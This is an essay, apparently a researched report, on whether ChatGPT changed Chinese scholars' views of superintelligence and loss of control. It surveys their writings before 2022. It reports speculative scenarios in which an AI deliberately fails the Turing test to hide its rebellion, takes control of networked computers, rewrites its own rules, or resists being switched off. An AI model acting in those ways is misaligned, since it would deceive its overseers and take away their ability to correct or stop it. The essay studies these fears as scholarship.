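# Did ChatGPT change Chinese scholars' estimates of superintelligence and loss-of-control risk?

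## What would count as a change of mind?

In the mid-2010s, Chinese philosophers and computer scientists were already arguing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Some feared it, some looked forward to it, and others thought the idea was confused. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, brought the argument to a much larger public. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, describes how Chinese technical and policy discussion of AI safety increased in the first half of 2023, when several senior scientists began to speak openly about risks that had been marginal in the debate. But more discussion does not by itself show that scholars changed their minds, because a professor who warned about superintelligence in 2023 may have believed the same for ten years, or may never have considered the question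 before being asked.

ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, an AI system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. OpenAI (2022) started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series and had human trainers write sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The trainers then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used those rankings to train the model to give answers people preferred. ChatGPT was free to use during what OpenAI called a research preview. OpenAI warned that the chatbot sometimes produced plausible-sounding nonsense. Its announcement didn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence, so anyone who took ChatGPT as evidence about either was making their own inference.

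OpenAI did not let people in mainland China or Hong Kong open ChatGPT accounts, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options*, although the Chinese authorities had not blocked the site at that point. People got round the rule by buying foreign phone numbers. AFP's *China's students leap Great Firewall to get homework help from ChatGPT* (2023) mentions a retailer who sold American numbers for 5.5 yuan, about 80 US cents, and a service on the messaging app WeChat that charged one yuan to pass on a question. Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that dozens of WeChat accounts offered ChatGPT in this way before some of them went offline. Around 10 February 2023, links to such workarounds reportedly disappeared from search results on WeChat and the shopping site Taobao, according to Freedom House's *Beijing’s impact on AI-generated content,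 COVID-19 deaths, Alibaba “golden shares”* (2023).

Most Chinese users of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or sound) have since come to it through domestic products. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives an official figure of 602 million users by December 2025. TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) lists Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek, all Chinese, as the leading apps in May 2026. "After ChatGPT" therefore refers only to a date, and doesn't imply that a particular scholar had used ChatGPT or any other AI product.

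### The terms, and where they slip

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, including China. Superintelligence goes well beyond that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in 2014, and some Chinese writers stay close to it. *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of AI"; Han, 2019), for example, describes a superintelligence that surpasses humans in intelligence and other respects, and so brings a risk that it will dominate, enslave or even eliminate them.

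Others add self-consciousness. Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, argued that the danger of AI lies in its self-consciousness rather than its capacity. ChatGPT was evidence about capacity, so someone who holds Zhao's 2019 position could be very impressed by it and consistently leave his estimate of the danger unchanged.

Not all scholars accept that AI progresses from narrow systems to AGI to superintelligence. Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity thesis about AI, and an ontological inquiry"), argues that this path has breaks, including one where AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, argue that general AI of the ChatGPT kind is impossible in principle, but they defend the theoretical premises for AI with features of consciousness. Whether they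 think advanced AI is possible therefore depends on which kind is meant.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Definitions differ on how hard it must be to regain control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where this is extremely costly or impossible. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it is enough that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature, found no agreed meaning, and proposed three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict"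 loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), is just as broad. A 2016 article, *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'strong AI' will change the world"), said that existing machines would not get out of control, except in the way that aircraft, dams and nuclear power can. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the computer scientist Zhang Bo said that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to control even when they are not very clever, not that machines were taking over. A quotation about "loss of control" is therefore weak evidence until you know which sense the speaker meant.

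Extinction risk, the possibility that AI ends humanity, is the extreme end of this range, and a person can fear loss of control without expecting extinction. Experts everywhere remain divided, which Bengio and colleagues attribute to different views about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them.

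### Who is speaking

The first group consists of academic philosophers. Zhao works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's research academy for the social sciences and humanities. Yang is at Fudan University in Shanghai, in an institute for the ethics of technology and the human future. Renmin University of China, in Beijing, is best known for the humanities and social sciences. Wang and Ma are in the philosophy department of Xiamen University, on the south-east coast.

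The second group consists of scientists who speak on the same questions. Zhang Bo is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs research institutes in the natural sciences and elects leading scientists as academicians. He teaches at Tsinghua University, where he helped found an AI research group in 1978. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the blog Logogram, describes Tsinghua and Peking University as the country's top two universities in AI. (The philosopher Han is at Peking University.) The essay also profiles the heads of two state-backed laboratories. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2018 that built some of China's first large language models. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does much of the country's best work on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

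These scholars are worth following partly because the government listens to them. Sheehan points out that academics make up much of the membership of Chinese government advisory bodies. Business executives, on the other hand, have a weaker voice in public debate in China than in the United States.

### Five questions and four outcomes

An estimate of the danger from superintelligence is really an answer to five questions:

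1. Is superintelligence possible at all?
2. If it is, when might it come?
3. How would it do harm?
4. What should people do about it?
5. How urgent is this?

A scholar can change one of these answers without changing the others. Moving the expected arrival of superintelligence from 2100 to 2040 does not imply a belief that it will be more dangerous. A scholar may also drop an old remedy because it now looks unworkable, while still fearing the same things.

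Showing a change of mind requires two dated texts by the same person, one from before 30 November 2022 and one from after, compared on each of the five questions separately. Different answers count as a revision. A worry or hope that comes back unchanged is a repeated view, even if more people now hear it. A person with no known earlier position has made a first statement, which shows new attention but cannot show a change of mind. Someone who denied before ChatGPT that superintelligence was a real danger, and still denies it, has maintained a rejection. If the later text doesn't address a question, the comparison has no result for that question, and the silence doesn't count as a retraction.

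Take an invented philosopher, Professor Lin, who published an essay on machine minds in 2018 and gave a lecture on them in 2024.

| Question | Essay, 2018 | Lecture, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible? | Yes, in principle | Yes | Repeated view |
| When? | Not for centuries | Perhaps within thirty years | Revision |
| How would it do harm? | A self-conscious machine would pursue its own ends | The same | Repeated view |
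| What should people do? | Nothing said | Ban research on machine consciousness | First statement |
| How urgent? | A matter for our descendants | Work must start now | Revision |

A newspaper report that ChatGPT had alarmed Professor Lin would be half right. Lin now gives a different date for the danger and considers it more urgent, but still describes the danger itself the same way. Suppose a colleague of Lin's had never written about AI before giving a frightening interview in 2023. The interview cannot count as a revision, however dramatic it is, because it is the colleague's first statement on every question. A second colleague argued in 2017 that machines have no purposes of their own and argued it again in 2025. His unchanged view is as much a finding about ChatGPT's influence as Lin's new dates are.

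Even Lin's revision establishes only the order of events. Newer models, foreign warnings and changes in Chinese policy all came in the same period, and any of them could have caused it. If Lin had also signed an international warning, such as the pause letter of March 2023 or the extinction statement that May, the signature would show agreement with that wording but would leave most of the table blank.

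### What public statements can hide

Public statements are imperfect evidence of what people think, and in China the most obvious reason is political. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, experienced people there generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and prominent figures sometimes repeat a message on instruction. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the advocacy group HRIC, also cites research showing that Chinese frameworks for AI safety and security treat content at odds with Party-approved narratives as a security risk. Still, the Logogram essay argues that intellectuals have considerable room to speak on their own subjects while the leadership has not settled on a clear opinion.

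That room changes as official positions appear. In October 2023, Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to always remain under human control, a phrase that Sheehan traces to a 2021 document by a ministry's expert committee. A scholar who used the phrase in 2018 was taking a position, but by 2024 a scholar using it may have been quoting official policy.

Reputation and money are also possible motives for statements about AI risk. The Logogram essay finds it plausible that some experts comment on AI safety largely to be counted among the world's far-sighted technical thinkers, and considers this most likely when their interest is recent and shallow. This suspicion applies mostly to an expert's first statements on the subject. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, which gives him some financial incentive to stress the dangers.

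Comparing a speaker's later text with an earlier one solves part of this problem. If the speaker had the same commercial reason to stress danger in both years, that reason can't explain why the texts differ. Only a pressure that changed between the two dates could be mistaken for a change of mind. The political room to discuss the subject and its prestige probably both changed after 2022, so they remain a problem.

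Publication dates can also mislead, because authors reach their conclusions before a journal publishes them. An article from the spring of 2023 that never mentions ChatGPT may well have been finished before ChatGPT was released.

Translation can also make it harder to tell what a scholar believes. Sheehan warns that *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese call for AI *anquan* may concern runaway machines, network security or politically sensitive content. Zhang has warned of catastrophe if AI develops *zhuguan yishi*, literally "subjective consciousness", and the Logogram essay takes him to mean something like long-term goals combined with strategic planning. If he means the phrase literally, he is making a claim about inner experience, and his answer to the third question would be different. Readers who don't know Chinese also depend on what translators select and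 how they frame it. Ding devoted *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to an essay by Zhao under the heading "The Bostrom of China?", which leads English readers to look for similarities to Bostrom before they start the essay.

Some foreign observers even doubt that there is a real Chinese debate to study. The American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was no parallel conversation about the risks in China. A related suspicion is that the Chinese warnings are a show for foreigners. The Logogram essay makes a good case against this. Most of the statements it collects are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English, so as propaganda they would have reached almost no foreigners.

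This removes the influence of a foreign audience but not of a domestic one, since a speaker at a Beijing conference may have officials and funders in the room. A talk in Chinese to a local audience still probably deserves more weight than a signature on an English text. The strongest evidence is a statement that contradicts what the speaker has already published, because contradicting oneself publicly is awkward.

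## What did Chinese scholars say about superintelligence before ChatGPT?

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. *人机对战再掀人工智能热议* (2016) ("Human–machine match stirs up AI debate again"), an article in the journal *Science & Technology Review*, reported that the result had revived the question of whether AI could surpass people. A Chinese computer had narrowly won a match against five grandmasters of Chinese chess in 2006, but Go has far more possible positions than chess, and good players rely on intuition as well as calculation. Two of China's best-known Go players, Nie Weiping and Ke Jie, had predicted that Lee would win easily.

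Chinese debate about superintelligence began at least a year before the match. In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long essay on the subject, and by February a Chinese translation was circulating widely on WeChat. Urban compared the birth of a superintelligence to an all-powerful god arriving on Earth, and asked whether it would be a kind one. Wang Weilian (2015), an AI researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in the magazine of the China Computer Federation with *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"). The singularity is the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and upend society. Wang asked whether any of this was science or just junk, and complained about hand-drawn charts with no sources and about readers who wondered whether people could only wait to die.

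Both sides argued over AlphaGo. A second article in *Science & Technology Review*, *奇点降临* (2016) ("The singularity arrives"), conceded that computers had overtaken people only in a few areas with clear goals and rules, but it defined the singularity differently, as the moment when a program can produce a program more powerful than itself, after which progress no longer depends on people. It claimed that deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, had come close to that moment or already passed it, and that AlphaGo was a new species that could keep evolving. This stretches the definition. AlphaGo got better at Go by adjusting the numbers in a network, which is far from inventing a better program, and DeepMind's engineers had designed both the network and its training procedure.

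Others saw nothing unusual. Zhu Shiqi (2016), who collected scientists' reactions for the news site Phoenix on the day of the first game, reported the view that people have always made tools that outdo them at something, which frees them for harder problems. A China Daily commentary was similarly headlined *AlphaGo an AI giant, still not a threat* (2016).

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie as well, by three games to none. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017) ("Does AI threaten humans? Two opposite views") described Chinese opinion as polarized by then, though it also included the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who fitted neither camp. Lee thought AI's main threats were to the world's economic balance and the distribution of power between countries. In April 2017 the physicist Stephen Hawking told a Beijing technology conference by video that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen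 to humanity, and the science outlet Zhishifenzi published his speech in Chinese and English. Sixth Tone (2017) partly credited Chinese science fiction, especially Liu Cixin's, with spreading the idea that AI's possibilities were limitless and threatening. The philosopher Xu Yingjin blamed science-fiction films for needless hope and panic about AI.

### Jiang Xiaoyuan, before and after AlphaGo

Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was warning about AI well before AlphaGo played Lee. Liu Liyuan (2015) quoted him at length in *人工智能是人类的"终结者"吗？* ("Is AI humanity's 'Terminator'?"), an April 2015 article in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*. Jiang called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things people were doing. He thought AI was still far from human intelligence, but he rejected the common argument that an imitation can never surpass what it imitates.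 He pointed out that there is no theorem that a creation can't outdo its creator, and that some children are cleverer than their parents.

Jiang's account of how people would lose control depended on how quickly AI would advance beyond the human level. Getting from existing systems to strong AI, by which he meant AI at roughly the human level, might take decades. Going from there to superintelligence might take only two years according to some forecasts, and thirty at most. If people lost control, they would start to lose it at the strong AI stage and lose it completely at superintelligence. Jiang also expected them to notice too late. AIs that meant to rebel would agree to fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to avoid alarming people. They wouldn't need robot bodies, because an AI on the internet could control thousands of other computers and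 order whatever it needed.

Jiang described what evidence would frighten him. He used to play against a program that studied experts' games online, and he won less than 20 per cent of the time until he found a line of play from the Ming dynasty that the online databases lacked. With it, he won 70 per cent. A programmer could have fixed this weakness with a rule telling the program to learn from anyone who kept beating it. Jiang said it would be frightening if the program ever came up with such a rule by itself, but he admitted that there was hardly any evidence of this so far.

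Liu also interviewed two people who were less worried. Li Jie, who directed a research centre at the University of Cincinnati, said that AI learns only within the limits of software that people write. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student at Jiang's own university, thought that understanding most of how the brain works would take decades or even a century. But like Jiang, Chen feared that no one could control which of the many conflicting values in human knowledge an AI would pick up.

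On 8 July 2017, a few weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, Jiang debated the question with the computer scientist Wei Hui, the brain scientist Lin Longnian and the sociologist Yu Hai in front of about 300 people. *Wenhui Bao* published the discussion as *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理"刹车"* (2017) ("AI: sprint for originality, brake for ethics"). Jiang now began with jobs. He said AI experts liked to claim that new technology creates jobs to replace the old ones, but also that AI could eventually do more than 90 per cent of all work. He asked whether the new jobs were part of that 90 per cent. He thought mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable, and that in the end AI might even destroy humanity.

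Lin replied that this wasn't certain, and that there was a 50 per cent chance we would wipe them out and a 50 per cent chance they would wipe us out. Jiang asked why anyone would build such things at those odds, and said that some technologies have to be stopped at the source.

Lin objected that American and British scientists would carry on whatever China did, and Jiang agreed. He called AI one of the controversial technologies that China now has no choice but to develop, and said China should approach military AI as it had once approached its nuclear weapons. Jiang was the most alarmed person on the stage, but he did not ask China to stop. He wanted people to regard the work as an evil that circumstances had forced on them, as he believed Einstein came to regard the atomic bomb.

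Even so, Jiang asked Wei what he could do about the dangers he already saw. Jiang compared AI to a tiger cub whose owners reassure themselves that it is still too small to eat anyone, and said it would make more sense to think about the danger before deciding whether to raise a tiger. Wei replied that while the risks are small or still controllable, researchers mostly think about whether something is technically challenging and feasible.

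Jiang made statements in 2015 and 2017, before and after AlphaGo's victories, so comparing them is a small test of the method applied to ChatGPT. His estimate of the danger hardly changed. In 2017 he still feared that AI would end humanity, and he repeated his remark about machines failing the Turing test on purpose. He also discussed stopping research and why China couldn't, but the 2015 article didn't cover this, so it counts as a first statement. He didn't return to the evidence that he had said would frighten him. Jiang was one of the people most likely to react to AlphaGo, the most famous AI result of the decade, but his statements show no revision of his views.

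Other scholars had similar fears for different reasons. In April 2019 the legal scholar Feng Xiang took questions at another *Wenhui Bao* event, published as *人工智能让我们害怕什么？* (2019) ("What does AI make us afraid of?"). Asked about the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human, Feng said that such rules assume a master-slave relationship, and he doubted that machines would accept it once they had surpassed people in many fields. He expected the danger to come from what people taught them. In his view, capitalist society puts self-interest first, and if machines learned that principle and began to pursue their own interests, humanity's destruction would begin.

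Among philosophers, Zhao Tingyang argued for taking superintelligence seriously in the 2018 essay that Ding translated. Han acknowledged the risk of domination or extinction but still defended a hopeful humanism. He thought the prevailing opinion contradicted itself, because people denied that human nature had to change and then despaired at AI's prospects. He argued that people improve their own intellect as they improve their machines, and should now deliberately direct their own evolution.

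### Scientists who wanted only tools

Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, argued in 2018 that serious researchers should not pursue strong AI. He took the same position in *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a panel discussion among Chinese scientists that Weijie Zhao (2022) edited for *National Science Review*. The discussion came out in April 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT, so it is useful late evidence of what established researchers thought before ChatGPT's release.

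The chair asked whether AI needed consciousness and emotion. Zhou said that computer scientists aim to make intelligent tools that obey and help people, and that he saw no need to create self-conscious organisms that "may disobey or even take the place of human beings on this planet". He thought the public felt threatened because it didn't understand what AI researchers were trying to do, and he wanted researchers to explain their aims better.

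Zhou held an unusual combination of views. He saw the danger of strong AI as a reason not to build it, but he was calm because he believed that most of his colleagues weren't trying to. He would have had reason to worry if they had started trying, or if systems built as tools had turned out to have abilities or aims that nobody intended.

Tan Tieniu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further and called an AI that reproduced human intelligence as a whole "neither possible nor necessary". He didn't want the field to make it a major research goal. He also said that whether AI is a devil or an angel depends on the person using it.

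The chair, the computer scientist Lin Huimin, argued that computers can't extend their own capabilities. He said it has been proved that no computer can automatically write a program for every possible requirement, and concluded that programming needs a creativity only humans have. If his argument were sound, it would rule out the self-improving program in the 2016 singularity article. But the proof shows only that computers can't meet every requirement. Nobody has shown that human programmers can either, so a machine could fall short of that standard and still write better programs than people do.

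Not everyone on the panel agreed that AI should remain a tool. The psychologist Fu Xiaolan thought that an AI meant to live and work among people as a counterpart would seem to need self-consciousness. At the 2017 event, Wei Hui had wanted a legal limit on giving AI self-consciousness, like the existing limits on cloning, while Lin Longnian expected countries to invest heavily in conscious robots. Chinese scientists thus disagreed about whether to build conscious machines and whether anyone could prevent it.

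A smaller group was already studying how to keep very capable AI safe. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for the safety risks of strong AI", 2021), Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their colleagues treated uncontrollable machine consciousness as one source of danger. Sheehan writes that such concerns appeared among China's leading scientists around 2020. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) puts their start in the late 2010s.

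### Bing Song's account of the calm

Bing Song directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a research institute that has brought Chinese philosophers together to discuss AI. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, she set out to explain why there had been much less panic in China than in the West about AI threatening human existence. She wrote mainly about philosophers trained in Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, and her explanation has three parts.

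First, none of these traditions puts human beings at the top of the universe, so a more capable being would not take that place from them. Confucians and Daoists share an old idea from the *I Ching* (*Book of Changes*) that heaven, earth and humanity belong together and that people flourish by following nature's laws. Confucians give people an active part in this order but expect them to respect its limits. Daoists stress the unity of humanity and nature even more, and their stories are full of immortals, so a digital being could be one more kind of super-being. Buddhists hold that all sentient beings are equal and that humans are only one kind among them.

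Second, the traditions treat change as normal. The *I Ching* describes a universe in constant change, and Confucians learned from it that people should anticipate and manage change. The Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi taught people to adapt. Buddhists see the world as we perceive it as impermanent and partly an illusion, which makes any particular upheaval less important.

Finally, all three traditions hold that a good society begins with self-cultivation, in which individuals examine and restrain themselves. Many Chinese philosophers therefore thought that humans might be the real problem, and that people who aren't ethically responsible can't build moral machines.

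Song's own essay complicates the link between these traditions and calm about AI. She says that Confucians seemed the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly and replace family relationships undermine the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests. That fear doesn't require superintelligence, so a Confucian could be alarmed about care robots and calm about extinction. She also notes that AI isn't a natural development, and that living in harmony with nature may sometimes mean suppressing it. And she says that many of the calm philosophers didn't believe machines would surpass people. The traditions explain less of their calm, since people have little reason to fear something they don't expect to happen.

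Song's account does not explain the alarmed scholars well. Feng's fear came from a critique of capitalism, and Jiang argued from technology, unemployment and the history of the bomb. Neither relied on a belief that humans stand above nature. The traditions can also support alarm. At the 2017 event, Yu Hai quoted a classical commentary on the *I Ching*, the book Song uses to explain why Chinese thinkers are calm. The line he quoted says that the great virtue of heaven and earth is to give life, and he concluded that an AI that led to human extinction would violate the highest principle of all.

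Her account also doesn't explain everyone who was calm. Eleven days after the debate, *Wenhui Bao* (2017) printed Yu's answer to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had predicted that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu said that machines have intellect but no consciousness, that a few creative people will always make the rules for algorithms rather than obey them, and that humanity won't let its own creation end it. He was confident because he thought human beings hold a special position, which is the opposite of Song's explanation. Her essay is most useful as a description of one group of philosophers, and it includes no measurements showing that China as a whole was calmer than the West.

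### Marxist readings and the human mode of existence

Marxist scholars had their own version of the dispute. In Marx's sense, alienation happens when something people have made comes to dominate them. Sun Weiping argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (2022) that AI was becoming an alien force of this kind. In Sun's view, intelligent technology now supports the whole of society, so it can dominate people openly or covertly and turn them into its "vassals". Sun called the technology immature, and his argument doesn't require superintelligence, because people can become dependent on systems that have no wishes.

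Wang Shuixing (2022) took the opposite side in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* ("AI and the 'new confirmation' of Marx's human essence"). He dismissed the singularity and the end of humanity as contrary to fact. He argued that AI confirms human creativity and will do away with capitalist wage labour and the capitalists who live off it. Yuan Wei (2021) had argued more mildly in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: to rule or to serve humanity?") that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from how people use it, which ultimately depends on how a society organises production. On these views, more capable AI gives no new reason for fear unless its ownership and use also change.

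The philosopher Wang Tian'en argued in 2022 that AI changes the human mode of existence. AI could do this without becoming smarter than people or escaping their control, and the change could be good, so his claim is not in itself a warning about superintelligence. Philosophers who said after ChatGPT that AI was transforming human existence were using an idea that Chinese philosophy already had.

### What was in print by November 2022

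Most of the positions that Chinese scholars took after ChatGPT therefore had earlier versions, including the fear of extinction, the wish to stop some research at the source, the view of AI as a tool, and the Marxist dismissal of the whole question. Governance was also a concern before ChatGPT. In 2019 the former diplomat Fu Ying led work on a set of AI principles that included controllability, as Singer and colleagues describe. At the 2022 panel, Tan named convincing fake text, voices and video as one of the most urgent problems and a threat to public and national security.

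None of these earlier texts suggests that chatbots might lead to superintelligence. The same panel discussed chatbots only because they might pick up violent or racist language from their training data. In 2017, Wei thought deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo and later ChatGPT, was so unlike the brain that it would fail within a few years as a route to brain-like AI. The pause letter and the extinction statement didn't exist yet, so scholars had no short international text on those questions to sign.

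Most participants in a Chinese survey, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), believed that strong AI was achievable and that people should develop it, but did not expect it within ten years. More of them expected it after 2050. The results came out in March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so they are a less reliable baseline than a text from 2022. Still, they suggest that a change of mind would be easiest to find among people who had always thought superintelligence possible and now expected it within their lifetimes.

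## Did Zhao Tingyang revise his view?

Zhao Tingyang had been writing about superintelligence for more than four years when ChatGPT came out, so he already had a view that it could change. His 2018 essay reached English readers through Ding, who had never heard of Zhao until a friend shared the essay. Ding asked a professor of political philosophy about Zhao's standing, and she said he was very influential in China.

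Zhao separated the near-term risks of AI from the long-term ones, and he had four near-term worries. The first was a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguished from the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The second was unemployment, and in discussing it he argued that Marx had failed to predict high technology. He also worried that AI would alienate people from one another and that armies would use it in weapons.

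None of these harms requires superintelligence. Cars, factory robots and armed drones can cause them while remaining tools, so anything Zhao said later about jobs or weapons would not show what he thought about superintelligence. He treated superintelligence separately, as a threat to human existence, and proposed baseline conditions for surviving it.

One condition was practically unlimited energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and a superintelligence wouldn't have to compete for resources. They could still come into conflict over land or metals, or if the superintelligence tried to stop people from switching it off. Another condition was a device, later known as the Gödel bomb, that would destroy any AI that tried to change its own program.

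The remaining condition was political. Zhao wanted a world order that he calls *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven". In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's later book, Xuejian Zhou describes *tianxia* as a system that excludes nobody, secures world peace and serves the shared interests of many cultures. Its global authority could restrict high-risk behaviour anywhere. According to Yang's essay on the continuity thesis, Zhao wanted such an authority because he thought limits on AI would only work if the whole world cooperated politically, which made the development of AI ultimately a political problem.

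In 2017 Lin Longnian objected to Jiang Xiaoyuan that other countries could carry on developing AI if China stopped. Tianxia would solve this problem, because a world authority could make every country stop. But no such authority exists, and one strong enough to inspect every laboratory would take a long time to build and would hold a dangerous amount of power. Someone who shared Zhao's views in 2018 and then came to expect superintelligence within ten years would have to lose confidence in tianxia as a safeguard, even if he still described the danger in the same way.

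### Why Zhao's superintelligence is self-conscious

In 2022 the Commercial Press published Zhao's *人工智能的神话或悲歌* (*The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*), a 155-page book that he must have finished before ChatGPT came out. He defines superintelligence as AI that is more capable than general AI and is also self-conscious. The "myth" in the title is the story of such a being arriving and upsetting humanity's position as the only thinking subject, and the "elegy" is for what might then happen to people.

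Zhao's argument starts from the Turing machine, Alan Turing's model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols by following fixed rules. Zhou reports that Zhao considers current AI still a machine of this kind. It has no point of view of its own, and it can't deal properly with infinity or with questions that refer back to itself. Zhao contrasts it with a possible "super Turing machine" that has subjectivity and free will. Such a machine could change its own programs, and even society's norms, to suit its needs or maximise its benefits. Zhao thinks humanity's existence would then be at risk.

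This is why the definition includes self-consciousness. If a machine never questions its rules, the people who wrote them still decide what it does, however capable it is. A self-conscious machine could treat those rules as one option among several and replace them. In his 2019 article, Zhao feared that an AI could reflect on its own system and so learn how to remake it with new rules. The danger would be greater if the AI could also invent its own language, as expressive as human natural language. The third chapter of the book returns to this idea. With a universal language, an AI could reinterpret and redefine every program system, including the one people had given it.

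In the 2019 article, Zhao also warned that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility comes from desires and values. This conflicts with a common proposal for making advanced AI safe, which is to teach it human values so that it wants what people want. On Zhao's account, this could give a machine with no reason to fight the same reasons people have.

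The comparison with a Turing machine is the weakest part of the argument. Ordinary computers can already run programs that read and alter their own code, and a Turing machine can simulate any of these programs. So if an AI becomes dangerous by changing its own program, it doesn't have to be a new kind of machine. Zhao could reply that he means something more demanding, a system that judges its rules and chooses new ones for its own reasons. That position is better, but the danger then depends on what counts as having reasons of one's own, which the theory of computation can't settle.

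It also matters whether Zhao uses "self-consciousness" to mean inner experience. If he does, his definition leaves out a very capable AI that feels nothing but resists being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. That AI would be as hard to control as a conscious one. If he only means the ability to examine and rewrite one's own system, the definition covers this case much better, and researchers could test for that ability without solving the problem of consciousness. The wording of the 2019 article fits this second reading, but the book's references to subjectivity and free will suggest that Zhao means more than an engineering ability.

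### The "upgrade of existence"

Zhao's best-known term in this debate is the "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级). Yang explains it as a revolution in the way people exist, which happens when the invention of a technology or an institution opens up new possible ways of living and defines a new possible world. Zhao thinks superintelligence would bring about such an upgrade once it took the form of a super Turing machine.

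The definition leaves open whether the new world will be better and who will live in it, although the term sounds optimistic and Yang reads it as stressing the positive side of the change. Writing or the modern state might qualify, since both made new ways of living possible. Zhou reports that in the book's first chapter Zhao treats AI as raising the problem of "de-existence", in which the existence of AI endangers the existence of people. The two ideas are compatible, because an invention could create a new world that excludes the people who made it.

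Wang Tian'en, the philosopher who argued in 2022 that AI changes the human mode of existence, adopted Zhao's term and made it the core of his own account. So the term was probably in use before ChatGPT.

Zhao did change a related idea between 2022 and 2023. He calls certain turning points in history "ontological events", meaning events that change the basis on which people exist. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare two of his definitions. On 31 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Zhao wrote in the newspaper *Chinese Social Sciences Today* that an ontological event contains the start of a new problem, gives human life and thought a new origin, and lays a foundation for how people exist. In the seventh issue of *Social Sciences in China* for 2023, he defined it by scale, so that any event qualifies if it has enough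 energy to transform the structure of civilisation and the way people exist, whether it produces a technology, a system of thought, an institution or a set of beliefs.

This documented difference between Zhao's writing before and after ChatGPT is a change in his theory of history, not a change of mind about AI. It is not an answer to any of the five questions about superintelligence. Zhao also didn't need the new definition to fit AI into his theory, because he had already called AI an ontological event in the 2022 book.

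Zhao's new definition of an ontological event could still cover language models, because it depends on the size of a technology's effects and does not require self-consciousness. A large language model that transformed education, work and government would qualify even if it never became a superintelligence in Zhao's sense. It is unknown whether Zhao had language models in mind when he changed the definition.

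### What ChatGPT could have changed for Zhao

The titles of two other articles from 2023, *GPT推进哲学问题了吗* ("Has GPT advanced philosophical questions?") and *替人工智能着想* ("Thinking on behalf of AI"), bear directly on the question. Searches by title turned up neither text. They are the most likely places for Zhao to have said what language models do and do not change, so this comparison would not include a revision made in either.

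Zhao's earlier writings show what ChatGPT would have had to do to worry him, but they support different conclusions about whether it did. It did not meet the standard he set in 2019. Zhao had warned about an AI that invents its own language, while ChatGPT produced fluent human language. It could describe how language models work, because people have written about this at length, but describing a system is much easier than deciding to remake it. OpenAI's engineers and trainers had determined how it behaved.

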